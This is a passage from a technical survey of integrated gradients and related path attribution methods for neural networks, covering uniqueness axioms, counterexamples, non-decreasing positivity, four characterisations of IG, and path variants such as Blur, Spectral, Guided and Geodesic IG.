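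The limit on path length keeps the average attribution finite. For F = x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), a path that goes n times clockwise round the square and then takes the diagonal gives the two features attributions of ½ + n and ½ − n. Without the limit, an ensemble could put probability 1/2 on two anticlockwise loops, 1/4 on four clockwise loops, 1/8 on eight anticlockwise loops, and so on. The loops would then contribute −1 + 1 − 1 + … to feature 1's average, a series with no sum. If all the loops ran clockwise, the averages would be infinity for feature 1 and minus infinity for feature 2, so the sum that completeness requires would be undefined.

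Lundstrom and colleagues left the conjecture open. They noted that Friedman's theorem is of little use here because it covers only monotone paths, and that a method not based on paths might satisfy the axioms.

### A method that no path ensemble reproduces

For smooth models there is such a method, and it follows from the gap in Lemma 1. Take two features and a twice continuously differentiable F. Write dᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ for the change in feature i, and let

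A(x, x′, F) = IG(x, x′, F) + c·(1, −1), with c = d₁d₂(d₁ − d₂)·∂₁∂₂F(x′)

The extra term moves an amount c from feature 2 to feature 1. Its size depends on how strongly the two features interact at the baseline. IG satisfies all six of the 2017 axioms, so it is enough to check the extra term:

- *Completeness*: c and −c cancel, so the total stays the same.
- *Linearity*: the mixed derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the mixed derivatives, and the changes d₁ and d₂ don't depend on F.
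- *Dummy*: if F ignores one of the features, its mixed derivative is zero.
- *Implementation invariance*: c depends only on the function, however the network computes it.
- *Sensitivity(a)*: if only one feature changes, the other change is zero, so c = 0 and the method agrees with IG.
- *Symmetry preservation*: the axiom applies only when the two features start equal and end equal, and then d₁ − d₂ = 0.

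For F = x₁x₂ with a zero baseline and input (2, 1), the mixed derivative is 1 and c = 2·1·(2 − 1) = 2. Integrated gradients gives the attributions (1, 1). This method adds c to the first and subtracts it from the second, giving (3, −1).

That result alone does not make the method a counterexample to Conjecture 1. A path that goes once clockwise around the box from (0, 0) to (2, 1) and then takes the straight line also gives (3, −1), because the box has area 2. However, an ensemble must use the same paths and weights for every model, and there is a family of models on which no ensemble always matches this method.

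Let F = x₁·sin(k·x₂), with the same baseline and input. Its partial derivative ∂₁F = sin(k·x₂) always lies between −1 and 1. Along a path of length at most L, feature 1 therefore receives at most L, and the same goes for any average of such paths, whatever the value of k. The mixed derivative at the baseline, on the other hand, is k. The method gives feature 1

2k + 2(1 − cos k)/k

where the second term is IG's attribution. This exceeds L once k is larger than L/2. At k = 100 it is about 200, although the output itself never goes beyond ±2 between the baseline and the input. No ensemble of paths of bounded length can keep up as k grows, and the argument works just as well if only the average length is finite. For smooth models, then, the four axioms allow methods that are not path methods in any reasonable sense.

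Dropping the factor d₁ − d₂ gives a variant that does not depend on units, because rescaling an input multiplies d₁d₂ and divides the mixed derivative by the same factor. The variant no longer preserves symmetry, but it satisfies the four axioms of Xu and colleagues. Their proposition is therefore false for smooth models, even if "path methods" includes ensembles of looping paths.

### Networks with kinks

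The mixed-derivative formula does not settle the conjecture for networks with kinks, because it requires a second derivative at the baseline. For example, min(x₁, x₂) has none at (0, 0). In a network made only of linear layers and ReLUs, the mixed derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the method is the same as IG away from the kinks.

A different extra term can detect the creases. Suppose both features rise from baseline to input, and let

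q(F) = lim [F(x′₁ + ε, x′₂ + ε) − F(x′₁ + ε, x′₂) − F(x′₁, x′₂ + ε) + F(x′₁, x′₂)] / ε

as the step ε shrinks to zero. (If a feature falls, its step goes downwards.) The limit exists for networks built from smooth layers and ReLUs. It is zero when F is smooth at the baseline, and it is 1 for min(x₁, x₂) at (0, 0). Now add d₁d₂(d₁ − d₂)·q(F)·(1, −1) to the Shapley–Shubik attribution, which exists even where IG does not. All six axioms hold, for the same reasons as before.

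The network ReLU(min(x₁, x₂, δ)), with δ small and positive, shows how this method differs from path ensembles. Between the same points, (0, 0) and (2, 1), the output rises only from 0 to δ, but q is still 1, so the method gives (2 + δ/2, −2 + δ/2). Along a path, feature 1 can receive credit only while x₁ lies between 0 and δ. As δ shrinks, any path of finite length travels less and less within that strip, so feature 1's attribution tends to zero under every ensemble of bounded length, while under the new method it stays above 2. Allowing looping paths therefore doesn't make the 2017 claim true for kinked networks either.

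### Routes that avoid the conjecture

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later characterised attribution methods without relying on Conjecture 1 or using paths. It considers analytic models and requires a method's attributions for a model's Taylor polynomials to approach its attributions for the model itself. Under this condition, a gradient-based method is completely determined by its attributions for monomials such as x₁x₂ and x₁x₂².

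With a zero baseline, the mixed-derivative method gives the same attributions as IG for every monomial except x₁x₂. It also meets the continuity condition, because every Taylor polynomial of degree two or more has the same mixed derivative at the baseline as the model. For polynomials, linearity, dummy and completeness let one choose separately how to split each mixed monomial among its variables. A path method has much less freedom, because a single curve determines all the splits.

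In 2025, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn returned to monotone paths using non-decreasing positivity, a condition from the 2022 paper that limits negative attributions. The detour, the loop and the mixed-derivative method all violate this condition.

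## Repaired uniqueness theorems, 2022 to 2025

Friedman's theorem allows only averages over monotone paths because it requires that a cost-sharing rule never assign a negative share. The 2017 argument omitted that condition, so it did not rule out the paths with detours and loops used in the 2022 counterexamples. Lundstrom and colleagues, who introduced those counterexamples, proposed a replacement condition in the same paper that makes sense for networks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn built on it in 2025, publishing four lists of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients (IG) satisfies.

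### Non-decreasing positivity

A model F is non-decreasing from x′ to x if its output never falls along any monotone path between them. In other words, at every point of the box, moving any feature towards its input value either raises the output or leaves it alone. *Non-decreasing positivity* (NDP) requires that

if F is non-decreasing from x′ to x, then Aᵢ(x, x′, F) ≥ 0 for every feature i.

A negative attribution means that a feature's change lowered the output. When F is non-decreasing, the change cannot lower the output, whatever values the other features take in the box. NDP still allows negative attributions for other models, such as (1, −1) for F = x₁ − x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1).

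Few networks are non-decreasing over a whole box, so the axiom may look too weak to matter. But together with completeness, linearity and dummy, it constrains every smooth model. Suppose feature i rises by dᵢ, and ∂ᵢF stays between m and M inside the box. Subtract m·xᵢ from F, then add linear terms in the other features until the result is non-decreasing. By NDP, feature i's attribution for the result is at least zero. The added terms contribute nothing to it, by dummy, and the subtracted term accounts for exactly m·dᵢ. Repeating the argument with −F gives the upper limit:

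m·dᵢ ≤ Aᵢ(x, x′, F) ≤ M·dᵢ

So the size of a feature's attribution can't exceed its steepest slope times the change in its value. For F = x₁·sin(100x₂) between (0, 0) and (2, 1), feature 1's slope stays between −1 and 1 and its value changes by 2, so its attribution must lie between −2 and 2. The mixed-derivative method gives feature 1 an attribution of about 200.

### From the axiom to monotone paths

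Lundstrom and colleagues proved that, for continuously differentiable models, the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, dummy and NDP are exactly the ensembles of monotone path methods. The ensembles satisfy NDP because monotone paths never give negative attributions for a non-decreasing model.

The converse reduces the problem to Friedman's theorem:

1. Fix a baseline and an input. Shift every feature so that its baseline value is zero, and flip the features that fall, so that none of them falls. Rewriting the method in these coordinates gives a rule with a zero baseline. This step does not need affine scale invariance, because nobody applies the method a second time in the new units.
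2. Show that only the model's behaviour inside the box matters. If two models agree there, their difference is zero throughout the box, so both the difference and its negative are non-decreasing. By NDP and linearity, all attributions for the difference are zero.
3. Add a linear term c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ that is steep enough to make the model non-decreasing, and subtract a constant so that the output at the baseline is zero.
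4. Apply Friedman's theorem to the result. NDP supplies the missing condition that shares are never negative, so the attributions are a weighted average over monotone paths.
5. Subtract the linear term again. Every monotone path gives feature i the same credit for it, cᵢ times the feature's change, and so do completeness and dummy. What remains is the same weighted average, applied to the original model.

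On the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1), both partial derivatives of F = −x₁x₂ go as low as −1, so adding x₁ + x₂ makes the function non-decreasing. For the sum x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, a monotone path gives feature 1 an attribution of 1 minus the area under the path. Subtracting the linear term's contribution of 1 leaves minus the area. Feature 1's attribution for F is the average of this value over the paths, which lies between −1 and 0.

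Adding NDP to the axioms also repairs the two results from 2020 that Lundstrom and colleagues had refuted. The proposition of Xu and colleagues becomes a special case of the new theorem, and affine scale invariance is no longer needed to derive path methods. Sundararajan and Najmi's theorem, which reduces attribution to two cost-sharing problems, becomes true because NDP keeps the shares in both problems non-negative.

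For networks with ReLU or max layers, the theorem also requires that the method be defined for the model in question and that almost all paths in the ensemble spend no time at points where the gradient is undefined. The proof bounds the network's attribution using smooth models. Lundstrom and colleagues construct smooth functions whose derivative with respect to feature i lies just below the network's and approaches it. By NDP, the network's attribution to feature i is at least as large as each of theirs. A matching construction from above gives upper bounds, and the two sets of bounds converge to the same limit.

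NDP is less suitable when IG is extended to hidden neurons, because the path through them may not be monotone, and their attributions can then violate the axiom. Lundstrom and colleagues develop such an extension in the same paper, so they evidently don't think NDP must always hold.

### Four characterisations

NDP restores the 2017 claim about path methods, but it still allows every monotone path method and every average of such methods, so Lundstrom and Razaviyayn needed further axioms to single out IG. In the table, "any" means any rule that turns an input, a baseline and a function into n numbers. Such a rule receives the function, not its implementation, so implementation invariance holds automatically and is not on any of the lists.

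| Distinctive axiom | Other axioms | Methods covered | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation with affine scale invariance | none | single monotone paths | analytic models and ReLU networks |
| Proportionality | linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, NDP | any | analytic models and ReLU networks |
| Symmetric monotonicity | linearity, completeness, dummy, and NDP for ReLU networks | any | analytic models and ReLU networks |
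| Rule for monomials | linearity, Taylor continuity | any | analytic models |

The results for ReLU networks cover only cases in which IG exists.

### Symmetry and units

The theorem about symmetry keeps the 2017 idea and adds affine scale invariance. If every feature changes between the baseline and the input, shifting and rescaling each feature turns the baseline into (0, …, 0) and the input into (1, …, 1). Every other path between such endpoints is therefore a shifted and rescaled copy of the path between these two points. On that path all the features start equal and end equal, so symmetry preservation keeps them equal throughout. The path is therefore the diagonal, and its copies are straight lines. Features that don't change between the baseline and the input stay constant along the path because it is monotone. The 2017 argument did not rule out the bent paths of 2021, whose shape depends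 on the endpoints. Affine scale invariance forbids that dependence.

Both restrictions on the class of methods are necessary. Without "single", the Shapley–Shubik average qualifies, and so does the whole family that Schut and colleagues describe. Without "monotone", so does this path for models with two features, stretched to fit each box:

(0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1) → (0, 0) → (0, 1) → (1, 1)

The path takes one edge route, returns along the diagonal and takes the other edge route. Its attributions are twice the Shapley–Shubik attributions minus those of IG. Both of those methods preserve symmetry, so this one does too. For x₁x₂² it gives (2/3, 1/3), whereas IG gives (1/3, 2/3). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the restriction to a single path by saying that it takes little computation, which is a practical reason rather than a claim about what makes an explanation right.

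Affine scale invariance is compelling for a table of patient data, where nobody wants the explanation to depend on whether temperatures are in Celsius or Fahrenheit. It is less compelling for photographs, whose pixels share a scale, but the proof has to rescale each pixel separately. Invariance when all the pixels are rescaled together is not enough. Let D be the largest change in any feature and consider the path

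γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + dᵢ · t^(|dᵢ|/D)

It is monotone, preserves symmetry and does not depend on the choice of a common unit for the inputs. For the function x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1/2), it gives attributions of (1/3, 1/6), whereas IG gives (1/4, 1/4).

### Proportionality

The second characterisation is a corrected form of Sundararajan and Najmi's Corollary 4.4, and its proof follows theirs. For a zero baseline and a non-decreasing model, NDP and completeness make the attribution method a cost-sharing rule, which is Aumann–Shapley by Friedman and Moulin's theorem. Adding and subtracting a linear term extends the result to models that can decrease, and affine scale invariance extends it to other endpoints.

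Friedman and Moulin assumed dummy, which this list omits, but the other axioms imply it. For example, they imply that feature 2 gets zero attribution for F = x₁ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. For any small ε > 0, proportionality, affine scale invariance and completeness give attributions (1, ε) for the model x₁ + εx₂. For the model εx₂, the attributions add up to ε and neither is negative, so feature 2 gets between 0 and ε. By linearity, feature 2's attribution for x₁ is the difference, which also lies between 0 and ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, this attribution is zero. The same argument works for powers of weighted sums, whose linear combinations include every polynomial.

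This also shows that the 2020 corollary, though wrong as stated, holds for polynomials once completeness is added to its axioms. NDP extends the result to other models because it ensures that models with nearly equal slopes have nearly equal attributions.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality at first seems more sensible for costs than for networks. If an investment's return depends only on the total invested, paying investors in proportion to their stakes is fair. But suppose a network detects whether two pixels together are bright enough, and its output climbs steeply from 0 to 1 as their total brightness passes 250. With a black baseline and pixels of brightness 200 and 100, proportionality requires attributions of 2/3 and 1/3. Yet neither pixel would trigger the detector alone, which is a good reason to give each of them half, as Shapley–Shubik does.

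This disagreement matters a great deal even though few networks depend only on the sum of their inputs, because linearity and affine scale invariance extend the attributions chosen for these simple detectors to every other model.

### Symmetric monotonicity

The third characterisation adapts Young's cost-sharing axiom. Suppose features i and j both change, and ∂ᵢF ≤ ∂ⱼG everywhere in the box, where F and G may be different models. Symmetric monotonicity requires

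Aᵢ(x, x′, F)/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ≤ Aⱼ(x, x′, G)/(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

so the feature with the larger slope gets at least as much credit per unit of change. Features that don't change get zero.

The proof finds a simpler model with the same slope. For F = x₁x₂ with a zero baseline, feature 1's slope is x₂. Feature 2 has the same slope in the model ½x₂², where it is the only feature that matters and so gets all the credit, or ½x₂ per unit of change. The axiom requires equal credit per unit for equal slopes, so feature 1 gets ½x₂ per unit for F, and ½x₁x₂ in total, which is half the output, as with IG. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repeat this substitution to determine the credit for all products of powers, and then approximate the slopes of any analytic model by polynomials. For ReLU networks they either add NDP or restate the axiom in terms of small finite steps, which are defined even where derivatives don't exist.

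The axiom selects the straight line only because it compares different features. If i and j are always the same feature, every monotone path method satisfies the axiom. Given completeness, linearity and dummy, this weaker version is equivalent to NDP for smooth models.

Young's axiom gives departments a reason to cut their costs. A network's inputs have no incentives, so the axiom needs a different defence for networks. One could argue that an attribution should reflect only a feature's local effects. But anyone who measures importance by the effect of removing a feature has reason to reject the axiom. For example, feature 1 in the model x₁x₂² and feature 2 in the model x₂³/3 have the same slope everywhere, x₂², so at (1, 1) with a zero baseline each must get 1/3. Yet setting the feature back to zero lowers the output by 1 in the first model and by only 1/3 in the second.

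### A rule for monomials

A monomial is a product of powers, such as x₁x₂². Lundstrom and Razaviyayn had shown in 2023 that a rule for monomials can determine a whole method. With a zero baseline, IG divides the output of x₁^m₁ · … · xₙ^mₙ in proportion to the exponents:

Aᵢ = mᵢ/(m₁ + … + mₙ) · F(x)

Their example is F = x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ at (2, 2), where the output is 2¹⁰¹. Along the straight line both features equal 2t, so feature 1 gets

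2 · ∫₀¹ 100·(2t)⁹⁹·(2t) dt = 100 · 2¹⁰¹ · ∫₀¹ t¹⁰⁰ dt = (100/101) · 2¹⁰¹

and feature 2 gets the remaining 1/101. Shapley–Shubik gives each feature half, because the output is zero until both have changed. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the even split naive and the split of 100 to 1 equitable, since the calculation multiplies by x₁ a hundred times and by x₂ only once.

This has some merit, because doubling x₁ multiplies the output by 2¹⁰⁰ while doubling x₂ only doubles it. But the rule depends on how the features are recorded. Suppose a model computes the value of a square plot of land as s²p, where s is the length of a side and p is the price per square metre. IG gives s twice as much credit as p. If the model receives the area a instead of s, it computes a·p and IG splits the credit evenly, though the plot and its value are the same. Affine scale invariance does not prevent this, because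 squaring is not a change of units. Shapley–Shubik splits the credit evenly in both cases.

Shapley–Shubik has an equally short characterisation. Any model is a unique sum of pure interactions, each of which is zero when any of its features is at the baseline. With a zero baseline, the pure interactions of 3x₁² + sin x₂ + x₁x₂² are its three terms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cite a theorem that Shapley–Shubik is the only linear method that splits every pure interaction evenly among its features. For this model, IG differs from Shapley–Shubik only on x₁x₂², where it gives one third to feature 1 and two thirds to feature 2.

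The 2023 and 2025 papers extend the result from monomials to other models by requiring Taylor continuity, which means that a method's attributions for the Taylor polynomials of F around the baseline must approach its attributions for F. Linearity is also necessary, although the 2025 wording of the theorem omits it. Without linearity, a method could follow the rule for single monomials and assign the entire attribution to feature 1 for all other models.

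A more serious problem is that IG itself can violate Taylor continuity. Both papers assume that the Taylor series of an analytic function converges throughout the box, but this is false for the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a standard network component. Its series around 0 converges only for inputs between −π and π. Between 0 and 4 the function rises by 0.48, while its Taylor polynomials of degree 1, 3, 5 and 7 change by 1, −0.33, 1.8 and −1.65, and the oscillations keep growing. With only one feature, IG's attributions equal these changes. The theorem therefore needs to be restricted to models whose Taylor series converges throughout the box. Alternatively, completeness and NDP can replace Taylor continuity, because they also extend a rule for polynomials to all smooth models.

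### Where IG does not exist

None of these theorems determines the attributions for max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1). IG is undefined there because the function is not differentiable anywhere on the straight line between the two points. Two methods could therefore agree with IG wherever it is defined and still give different attributions in this case.

For a fixed baseline, such inputs are mathematically rare, because the creases have zero volume and almost no straight line from the baseline runs along them for any distance. But real inputs are not random points. In an evenly white patch of a photograph, neighbouring pixels stay equal along the whole path from a black baseline, so a layer that takes the maximum over neighbouring values can have a tie at every step.

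Lundstrom and Razaviyayn link ReLU networks to analytic ones by replacing each ReLU with the softplus function

s_α(z) = ln(1 + e^(αz))/α

which is smooth and approaches ReLU as α grows. They prove that the IG attributions of the smoothed network approach those of the original if the straight line spends almost no time where the original has a crease. For max(x₁, x₂), written as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, the input (1, 0.9) gives feature 1 an attribution of 1. The smoothed versions give it 0.62, 0.93 and 0.993 for α = 10, 100 and 1,000.

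Using this limit to define IG on the crease as well would violate both implementation invariance and symmetry preservation, because the limit depends on how the network is built. At (1, 1), the smoothed network gives (1/2, 1/2) for every α, which looks right. But the maximum can also be written as ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) + x₂, since a second ReLU changes nothing, and smoothing this version gives (1/3, 2/3) for every α.

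### Rotating the coordinates

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a separate argument for IG in *Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its researchers wanted to measure how strongly a feature in one hidden layer influences a feature in the next. The activations of a hidden layer form a vector, and the researchers see no reason to prefer one set of axes for describing it, so they add *consistency under coordinate transformations* to implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and dummy. If one rotates the axes so that the activation vector, measured from the baseline, lies along a single axis, that axis must receive the whole attribution.

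The argument has the same gap as the 2017 one. It uses Friedman's theorem to show that the first four axioms leave only averages of monotone paths, without assuming a condition like NDP. The new axiom doesn't close this gap and, read literally, adds very little. After the rotation, only one coordinate differs from its baseline value, and both Shapley–Shubik and the mixed-derivative method assign the entire attribution to that coordinate. Both methods satisfy all five axioms as the post words them, even though the mixed-derivative method isn't a path method.

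The proof sketch relies on a stronger assumption, that the path stays the same curve in space when the axes rotate. Let r measure distance along the straight line and s distance away from it, and take the model F = r·e^(−s²). On a path that leaves the line and returns, the perpendicular direction gets

∫ (1 − e^(−s²)) dr

which is positive if r always increases, as it does on a monotone path. On the edge route from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (1, 1), it comes to about 0.20 out of a total of 1.41, where the axiom demands zero. An average of monotone paths can't cancel this, since none of them contributes a negative amount. With NDP added and the stronger assumption stated openly, the argument does single out IG.

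That assumption is reasonable for hidden layers if their axes are arbitrary. It makes little sense for a table with columns for age and income, where a rotated axis has no meaning. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), a related study of interactions between layers, repeats the claim that IG "uniquely satisfies" the five properties and gives this as the reason for choosing IG. The post is more cautious in other respects. Its title calls IG only a "decent" attribution method, and its authors say they have no principled way to choose the baseline.

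### Whether the theorems assume the path

Sarpong and Commey accept that the different characterisations strengthen the case for IG, but they object that each one "fixes the attribution class and the path in advance". The theorem about symmetry does fix the class, because it considers only single monotone paths, but it does not assume that the path is straight. The objection is wrong about the other three theorems. Their axioms cover any rule that assigns n numbers to an input, a baseline and a function. These axioms do not mention paths, and the proofs derive the straight line from them.

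A weaker version of the objection does hold for ReLU networks, because the theorems cover only cases in which the integral along the straight line exists. But this restriction excludes no competing method before the axioms are applied. The theorems still cover all smooth models, and Shapley–Shubik and the bent-path methods give attributions for those too.

Sarpong and Commey are right that IG still depends on assumptions. Agreement among several theorems supports it less than it may appear to, because the distinctive axioms of the last three characterisations all lead to the same division of monomials. Someone who prefers an even split for x₁x₂² must reject each of these axioms, and can appeal to the characterisations of Shapley–Shubik instead.

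Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists, and they do not claim that their theorems settle the choice of method. They point out that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property. They think the distinctive axioms indicate when IG is preferable, and expect that properties suited to other contexts may exclude it.

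## Methods with other paths and baselines, 2020 to 2026

Other researchers had been replacing IG's straight-line path for five years when Lundstrom and Razaviyayn published their four uniqueness theorems. Most of them worked on images, where IG often gives large attributions to scattered background pixels, and they blamed this on the path. Some of their paths depend only on the input and the baseline, so the attributions are still linear in the model. Others also depend on the model, which usually breaks linearity.

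### From blurred to sharp

Xu and colleagues wanted a path that only removes information when followed backwards, from the photograph to the baseline, so they required that bright spots never get brighter and dark spots never get darker in that direction. The straight line to a black baseline breaks this rule because it dims the photograph, which makes dark spots darker. A baseline of random noise is worse because it creates new spots. They suspected that this was why, in one photograph of a starfish, IG had highlighted areas outside the starfish.

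Blur IG meets their requirement by going from a heavy blur to the sharp image. Let L(α) be the image after a Gaussian blur of strength α. The attribution to pixel i is

Aᵢ = ∫ ∂ᵢF(L(α)) · (dLᵢ/dα) dα

with α running from infinity down to 0. In practice the calculation starts at a finite blur that is strong enough to leave nothing recognisable. The stage at which credit builds up also shows how fine a detail the network relies on. In one network, most of the credit for "maltese dog" came at lower levels of blur than the credit for "steel arch bridge".

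Blur IG satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, but not symmetry preservation. For example, consider blurring as brightness flowing between neighbours in a row of three pixels with brightness (1, 1, 0). The first two pixels both go from 2/3 to 1 along the path, but the second stays darker for longer because it is next to the dark pixel. Their attributions for the symmetric function F = x₁x₂ are therefore unequal, at 17/72 and 23/72. Xu and colleagues reject symmetry preservation as an axiom for images.

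The path is not always monotone either. In the row (1, 0, 1/2), the third pixel has the same brightness at both ends of the path but dips in between. For F = x₁(1 − x₃), that pixel gets an attribution of −1/32, which violates non-decreasing positivity because no move from the blurred image towards the sharp one lowers the output.

Xu and colleagues measured how well attributions separate the pixels inside hand-drawn boxes from those outside, using AUC, a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On 9,684 ImageNet photographs, Blur IG scored 0.738 and IG with a black baseline scored 0.710. On retinal scans with marked lesions, their scores were nearly the same, at 0.831 and 0.828 respectively.

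### From large patterns to small ones

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (May 2026) traces the speckle in attribution maps to fine detail. The straight-line path adds texture and noise at the same rate as the main shapes, and networks are sensitive to fine detail, so gradients early in the path can be erratic.

Spectral IG treats the difference between input and baseline as a matrix and applies a singular value decomposition. This writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each a column multiplied by a row, with sizes σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … The path switches on the largest patterns first. Pattern i starts to appear at

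sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

and is complete at sᵢ + ω, where 0 is the start of the path and 1 the end. The authors use ω = 0.4. The largest pattern then appears between 0 and 0.4, a pattern half its size between 0.3 and 0.7, and the faintest ones between about 0.6 and 1. With ω = 1 all the patterns appear together and the method is IG.

The Spectral IG paper proves completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and a geometric kind of symmetry. Linearity also holds, because the path doesn't depend on the model. But Spectral IG breaks symmetry preservation and its path is not monotone, so the claim that it preserves IG's "full axiomatic guarantees" is too strong. Suppose a four-pixel image has a black baseline, and the input has brightness 1 everywhere except the bottom right corner, which stays black. Two fifths of the way along the path, the top left pixel is at 1.16, the top right is at 0.74,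 and the bottom right is at 0.41. The path is not monotone because the top left pixel must then fall back to 1 and the bottom right to 0. If the model is the product of the two top pixels, they receive attributions of about 0.28 and 0.72, although they are interchangeable in the model and have equal values in both the baseline and the input.

The main experiment used three sets of photographs and three networks. It added pixels in order of attribution and measured how quickly the network's confidence rose, then removed them in the same order and measured how quickly it fell. The score is the average confidence as pixels are added minus the average as they are removed. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, Spectral IG scored 0.342, Blur IG 0.312, Guided IG 0.251 and IG 0.159. Spectral IG came first in seven of the nine combinations of photograph set and network, but took 16% longer than IG.

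The paper cautions that switching on the largest patterns first is optimal only for approximating the image, which does not make the attributions faithful to the network. In a small trial on text, the method did about as well as IG only when ω was large, which makes the path nearly straight.

### Paths that depend on the model

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) traces the problem to the shape of the network's output surface. At many points on the straight line, the gradient is much larger than the rate at which the output changes along the line. Individual pixels then accumulate large attributions that have little to do with the change in output. These attributions need not cancel along the path, because the gradients at different points tend to be similar.

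Guided IG computes the gradient before each step. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their input values, it moves only the 10% whose partial derivatives have the smallest absolute values. The resulting path can stray far from the straight line. To prevent this, users can set anchors, which are points on the line that the path must pass through.

On ImageNet photographs with the Inception network, Guided IG scored 0.712 in the box test and IG scored 0.655. On retinal scans, Guided IG did much worse than IG, scoring 0.619 against 0.833, but adding 20 anchors raised its score to 0.863.

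The authors claim completeness, both sensitivity axioms, implementation invariance and symmetry preservation. They leave additivity for "further study", and it fails in a simple case. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), and take the models

F = x₁x₂ + x₁ and G = 2x₂

Guided IG can violate linearity because its path depends on the function. Suppose that it moves one feature at a time from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), starting with the feature whose partial derivative is smallest in absolute value. Let F = x₁x₂ + x₁ and G = 2x₂. For F, the partial derivatives at the baseline are 1 and 0, so x₂ moves first and gets 0, and then x₁ moves and gets 2. For G, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 2 on any path. Linearity therefore requires each feature to get 2 for F + G = x₁x₂ + x₁ + 2x₂. But the partial derivatives of F + G at the baseline are 1 and 2, so x₁ moves first and gets 1, and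 then x₂ moves and gets 3.

| Model | Guided IG | IG |
|---|---|---|
| F | (2, 0) | (3/2, 1/2) |
| G | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| F + G | (1, 3) | (3/2, 5/2) |
| Linearity requires for F + G | (2, 2) | (3/2, 5/2) |

Adding G halved the attribution to feature 1, although G does not depend on feature 1. With a fixed path γ this cannot happen, because

∫ ∂ᵢ(F + G)(γ) dγᵢ = ∫ ∂ᵢF(γ) dγᵢ + ∫ ∂ᵢG(γ) dγᵢ

Guided IG follows one curve for F and another for F + G, so the equation no longer applies.

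Guided IG's attributions also depend on the features' units, which violates affine scale invariance. Recording feature 2 in units a quarter as large reduces its partial derivative in F + G at the baseline from 2 to 1/2. Guided IG then moves feature 2 first and gives (2, 2) instead of (1, 3).

The uniqueness theorems don't apply to methods such as Guided IG, which use the model to choose the path. Three of the four characterisations of IG assume linearity, and the fourth covers only paths chosen without reference to the model. Guided IG is therefore not a counterexample to any of them, but they don't justify it either, even though its path is monotone and it satisfies several of the same axioms.

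Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attributions in Path Methods*, argue that the freedom to choose a path makes attributions ambiguous, so they choose the path whose attributions are most unequal. For three features, this rule ranks (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) above (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The resulting pictures are sparse and easy to read, but it is not clear why a sparse answer should be the right one. For F = x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the attributions (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie for best among monotone paths, and both rank above the even split.

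### Geodesic IG and strong completeness

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, also route the path around steep regions. To show a fault in IG with only two features, they trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. The network's output was nearly flat except at the boundary between the crescents, so moving a point slightly further from the boundary should hardly matter. Yet IG gave some of these points a large positive attribution for one feature and a large negative one for the other. The line from the baseline to those points ran mostly through the steep boundary region.

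Geodesic IG looks for a short path that avoids large gradients. For small models, it connects each data point to its nearest neighbours, weights each connection by its length times the average gradient size along it, and finds the route from baseline to input with the lowest total weight. For large models, where this would need too many points, it starts with a straight line and adjusts the path by numerical optimisation.

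Salek and Enguehard write that the method keeps all of IG's axioms and is the only path-based method that satisfies a new one, *strong completeness*:

|A₁| + … + |Aₙ| = |F(x) − F(x′)|

Neither claim is right. Linearity generally fails, as it does for Guided IG, because the path depends on the model. Symmetry can fail too. If a model with two interchangeable features has a steep hill halfway along the diagonal, two paths can tie for best, one on each side of the hill, and each treats the features differently.

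Strong completeness is a strange requirement because, together with ordinary completeness, it means that no two features may have attributions of opposite sign. For F = x₁ − x₂, every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives attributions of (1, −1). Their absolute values sum to 2, but the output does not change, so no path method satisfies the axiom for this model. For F = x₁ + x₂, every path satisfies it. The proof assumes that a shortest path always runs parallel to the gradient, but for x₁ − x₂ a path parallel to the gradient never reaches (1, 1).

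The first experiment used 10,000 points from the two crescents, with varying amounts of noise. Salek and Enguehard ranked each point by the sum of its absolute attributions and measured the share of the top half that the network had assigned to the upper crescent. They plotted this share against the noise level, from 0.05 to 0.65, and took the area under the curve as the score, so a perfect method would score 0.6. The nearest-neighbour version of Geodesic IG scored 0.531, IG 0.487, Guided IG 0.361 and random attributions 0.299. The test favours Geodesic IG by design. If strong completeness holds, the sum of absolute attributions equals the change in the network's output, so the ranking follows the network's predictions.

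The second, more informative experiment used 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC collection and measured how much the predicted probability fell when the pixels with the largest attributions were hidden. Geodesic IG scored 0.27, IG 0.21, Guided IG 0.20 and random attributions 0.16. Explaining the 100 photographs took 23 hours on one graphics processor, or about 14 minutes each.

### Reweighting the straight line

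It is also possible to keep the line and change how much each part of it counts. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, pick a random point on the line between the baseline and the input, use it as a new baseline, and average the IG attributions over many such choices. They prove that this equals a single weighted integral,

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ G(t) · ∂ᵢF(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

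where G(t) is the probability that the random point lies in the first fraction t of the line. If all points are equally likely, G(t) = t, so gradients near the baseline count for little and those near the input count almost fully. The calculation costs no more than IG.

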